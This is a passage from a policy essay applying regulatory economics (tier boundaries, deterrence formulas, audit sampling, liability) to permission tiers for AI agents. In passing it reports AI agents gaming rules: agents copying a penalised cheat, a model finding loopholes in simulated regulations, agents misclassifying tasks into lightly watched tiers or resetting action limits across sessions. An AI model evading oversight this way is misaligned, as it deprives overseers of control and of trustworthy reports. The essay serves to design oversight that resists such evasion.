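A tier boundary is also easier to avoid when the overseen party can easily change what the rule measures. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese fuel-economy rules, which relax in steps as a car's weight rises. They estimate that carmakers made 10% of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road, and a rough estimate of the cost to society is $1 billion a year.

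In Ito and Sallee's model, the damage is greater when makers can more easily adjust the secondary attribute, in this case weight. A good attribute for a tier boundary is therefore one that people would lose a lot by changing. Nvidia's customers lost little when it slowed the link between chips, but much more when it cut the H20's computing power. Varying the standard by attribute still has the benefit of requiring less improvement from makers who would find it expensive. In Ito and Sallee's simulation, this made the varied standard more efficient than a uniform one, unless makers could trade compliance with one another.

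New products tend to appear just on the favoured side of a tax boundary. Indonesia taxed motorcycles lightly, and manufacturers began selling a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more than panel trucks, and panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015), by Kleven and Slemrod, examines where to draw the line when manufacturers can design products around it. Their answer for the simplest case, with two goods and two tax rates, is to put the line close to the lightly taxed good.

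If a vehicle counts as a motorcycle only when it is almost a plain motorcycle, then a vehicle that qualifies can't replace a car. The same approach would put the line for AI chips just above the ordinary gaming chip, well below the chips that worry officials. That line would also catch some powerful gaming chips that BIS did not want to restrict, so a line that is hard to avoid by redesigning a product tends to burden a larger number of honest makers.

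### Who classifies, and how precise the rule should be

An outside classifier helps most where the boundary depends on purpose, because the party being overseen controls most of the evidence about its purpose. *Walking a Fine Line*, a study of tax law, identifies four ways authorities draw lines: general rules, decisions in individual disputes, private letter rulings and licensing. With a private letter ruling, a taxpayer describes a plan and learns in advance how the authority will treat it. This suits an honest company with an unclear case, but a company that expects an unfavorable ruling won't request one.

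Licensing covers everyone, but it causes delay and requires a large staff. EU lawmakers considered a version of it for high-risk AI and then dropped it. It would be cheaper to use outside review only for cases near the line and let everyone else classify themselves, but the authority would need a register good enough to show which cases were close. Slemrod points out that a notch confines disputes to cases close to it but makes each dispute more bitter, because so much depends on the answer.

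A tier boundary can be a precise rule, such as $10,000 in cash, or a broad standard, such as a ban on arrangements meant to avoid a report. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule they can easily work out than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

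Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule costs $1 million to write, while a standard costs $100,000 to write but $50 more than the rule each time someone applies it. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 18,000 cases, which a large fleet of AI agents could produce in an afternoon. But AI also makes standards cheaper to apply. If an automatic check cuts the extra $50 to five cents, the rule becomes cheaper only after 18 million cases. That strengthens the argument for broad standards in permission tiers, as long as the automatic check interprets them well.

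Most of the regimes in the eight cases need both precise rules and broader standards. A precise line settles ordinary cases quickly, and an anti-avoidance rule covers arrangements that stay within the line but defeat its purpose. The US law against splitting deposits works this way, though it also harmed some shopkeepers and restaurant owners whose deposits looked suspicious. Standards also become more like rules with use. For example, US tax law uses a twenty-factor test to separate employees from independent contractors, and Slemrod expects work arrangements to bunch near the boundary once rulings make clear which combinations of factors fall on each side.

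### Revising the line on a schedule

Some US bank thresholds already move with inflation. The intermediate class for community lending ran from $250 million to $1 billion when it began in 2005. The 2026 range is $412 million to $1.649 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026), so both ends have risen by about 65%. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that banking associations want automatic indexing for the 2019 thresholds too, along with a one-time increase to reflect growth and inflation since then.

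Indexing suits a threshold that inflation has unintentionally made stricter. It is less useful for chips or training compute, because no price index measures how much capability a given number now represents. Those thresholds need review by people who can change both what the rule measures and where the threshold is set. Regular reviews would close known gaps sooner. The known gap for renting chips abroad stayed open for three years.

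Each review also gives companies an occasion to lobby. Zywicki argues that an arbitrary line gives firms and interest groups a strong reason to try to move, preserve or exploit it. An announced change also gives people a reason to time their actions around it. The top US tax rate on capital gains rose from 20% in 1986 to 28% in 1987, and investors sold an unusually large amount at the end of 1986. AI companies have a similar reason to launch hiring tools in the EU before December 2027. A regulator can weaken that incentive by setting a deadline for older products to comply, as the EU did for systems meant for public authorities.

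### How much of the lower tier to check

Even with better boundaries, people can lie about which tier their work belongs in, so an overseer has to check some of the work in the lower tier to find false classifications. The economics of deterrence gives a rough idea of how much to check. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives.

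Let g be the gain from moving work to the lower tier, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. On average the person pays q × F, so moving down pays when g > qF. Deterrence needs qF to be at least g, or:

q ≥ g/F

If a person gains $10,000 by moving work into the lower tier and the penalty for being caught is $200,000, an overseer should check at least 5% of the work in that tier, chosen at random, so that the expected penalty is at least $10,000. At 4%, the expected penalty would be only $8,000, and a person who moved work down would come out $2,000 ahead on average.

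The 5% figure assumes that every check detects the move. If a check finds only half of the cases, the overseer must check 10%. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the detection rate was 13.6% for people and 89% for the automatic check. At those rates, the overseer would have to check about 37% with human reviewers or 5.6% with the automatic check. Spotting a misclassified task differs from spotting a dangerous command, so these figures only illustrate how much the quality of a check matters.

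Gains also vary, and a firm that stands to gain $30,000 would need a 15% chance of detection to be deterred. If every firm stands to gain $10,000 and an overseer can check only 2% of them, spreading the checks evenly would deter none. Checking 40% of the firms at a rate of 5% and ignoring the rest would deter that 40%. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit this idea to Lando and Shavell and give the example of auditing taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. This works because people seldom change their surnames. If firms or agents could choose their group, the unchecked group would become a new and even lighter tier.

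The formula also suggests that an overseer could save money by raising the penalty. With F at $2 million, checking 0.5% would be enough. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and a huge penalty does serious harm to anyone who receives it by mistake. Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment affects the number of offences more than the severity does. Polinsky and Shavell add that an overseer shouldn't try to deter every harmful act, because at some point further checks cost more than the harm they prevent.

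An overseer can also lower g, the gain from avoiding the strict route, by making that route faster. If it takes one minute instead of twenty, the time saved by avoiding it falls by 95%. For a firm or agent that cares only about speed, this might discourage avoidance more than extra checks would.

### When the penalty means nothing to the agent

An AI agent has no money of its own, so a fine can't deter it. It is an extreme example of the people and firms Shavell (1986) analyses in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, who cause more harm than they can pay for. For a fine to deter avoidance, the chance of detection (q) must be at least the gain from avoidance (g) divided by the fine (F). As F shrinks below g, the required q rises above 100%, which is impossible. If g is $10,000 and F is $5,000, for example, q would have to be 200%.

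A developer could shut down or retrain an agent that broke the rules, but this deters the agent only if it considers that possibility when it acts. The evidence so far suggests that penalties have a limited effect. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after reading that an audit had penalised it, and the model in the simulated regulations still found most of the loopholes when penalties were much heavier.

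Reversing the agent's action takes away its gain, g, but is a weak deterrent on its own. If the overseer detects and reverses a fraction q of the moves, the agent keeps (1 − q) × g on average, so an agent that loses nothing by failing has a reason to try unless q is 100%. Even if each attempt costs the agent $1,000 in effort and would gain it $10,000, the overseer must detect and reverse at least 90% of attempts to remove the incentive. Reversal is valuable mainly because it limits the harm, and it works best before the action takes effect. A payment held for an hour before it leaves the account is much easier to reverse than one that has reached a stranger.

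Detection is useful even when it doesn't deter. Suppose an agent puts every task in the wrong tier, and a reliable check covers a random 5% of tasks. The check has a 92% chance of catching the agent within its first 50 tasks. The developer can then correct every copy of the agent, whereas catching one person who splits deposits doesn't change the others.

Unlike the agent, the company that deploys it can pay a fine, so making the company liable restores some of the deterrence. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions, and often benefits when the agent takes a faster route. A $200,000 penalty gives it a reason to run its own checks. But a small deployer may be unable to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, examines rules that require a party to own enough assets or carry insurance before it engages in a risky activity. Such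 rules can make parties more careful, but they may also shut out poorer ones whose activities would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can observe it, and to weaken care if the insurer can't. To observe the care taken with an AI agent, the insurer would probably need records of what the agent did and what checks the deployer ran.

### Permission tiers that agents cannot choose

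No one has yet tested these design choices on agents that can pick between a closely watched route and a lightly watched one, but the other cases suggest some principles.

Limits should apply to a whole task as well as to each action. An agent that may delete ten files without approval can delete a thousand in a hundred steps if each step starts a new count. A task limit would apply to the total number of deletions, payments or messages, including those made by other agents the first one asks for help. The count should carry over when a new session continues the same job, so that an agent can't reset it by starting a new session. Some tasks legitimately involve a thousand deletions, so a person needs a quick way to approve a higher limit in advance.

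An agent should not assign its own tier. A separate program can classify each action by its likely effects, such as moving money, changing a live system or sending data outside the company, without relying on the agent's account of its purpose. The agent could still ask for a stricter tier, since an honest agent may notice a danger that the program misses. Companies may also need to limit the permission rules that users write, since many of those rules are very broad.

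Reviewers should check a random sample of finished work in the lowest tier, and the agent should not be able to predict which tasks they will pick. They should see the record of the whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to work that belongs in a higher tier, as with the office agent that ends up ranking applicants. The share of work checked can rise with the stakes, from perhaps 1% of tasks that only read files to every task that spends a large sum.

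### Tired reviewers, false alarms and honest users

Random checks take time. In a lower tier with 10,000 tasks a week, a 5% sample is 500 tasks, or about 83 hours of work at ten minutes each. Most checks will find nothing, and some will flag tasks that are already in the right tier. Suppose 1% of the sampled tasks belong in a higher tier, and reviewers recognise 90% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They will flag four or five tasks correctly and about 25 by mistake, so roughly 85% of their flags will be false alarms.

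Attaching automatic penalties to a flag is therefore dangerous. Officials seized lawfully earned cash when they acted on a suspicious pattern before hearing an explanation. Giving 30 flagged tasks a second, more careful review is a small burden by comparison.

Reviewers also get tired, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Reviewing a 5% sample involves less reading than approving every action, but a reviewer who finds only one misclassified task in a hundred may stop looking closely. A company can measure this by mixing in tasks it knows are misclassified and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they start catching fewer, the company can shorten shifts or use an automatic check for the first pass. Automatic checks don't get tired, but they may repeat an error in every similar case.

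A broad standard, such as a rule against "unusual" or "evasive" behaviour by agents, would let a deployer stop schemes that no one foresaw, but it would also interrupt agents whose work is merely strange. A programmer whose agent keeps stopping for approval during an ordinary clean-up job will be tempted to switch the checks off. Published examples of what falls in each tier and a fast way to contest decisions would help, but not much if the strict tier covers so much harmless work that people spend their day waiting for approval.
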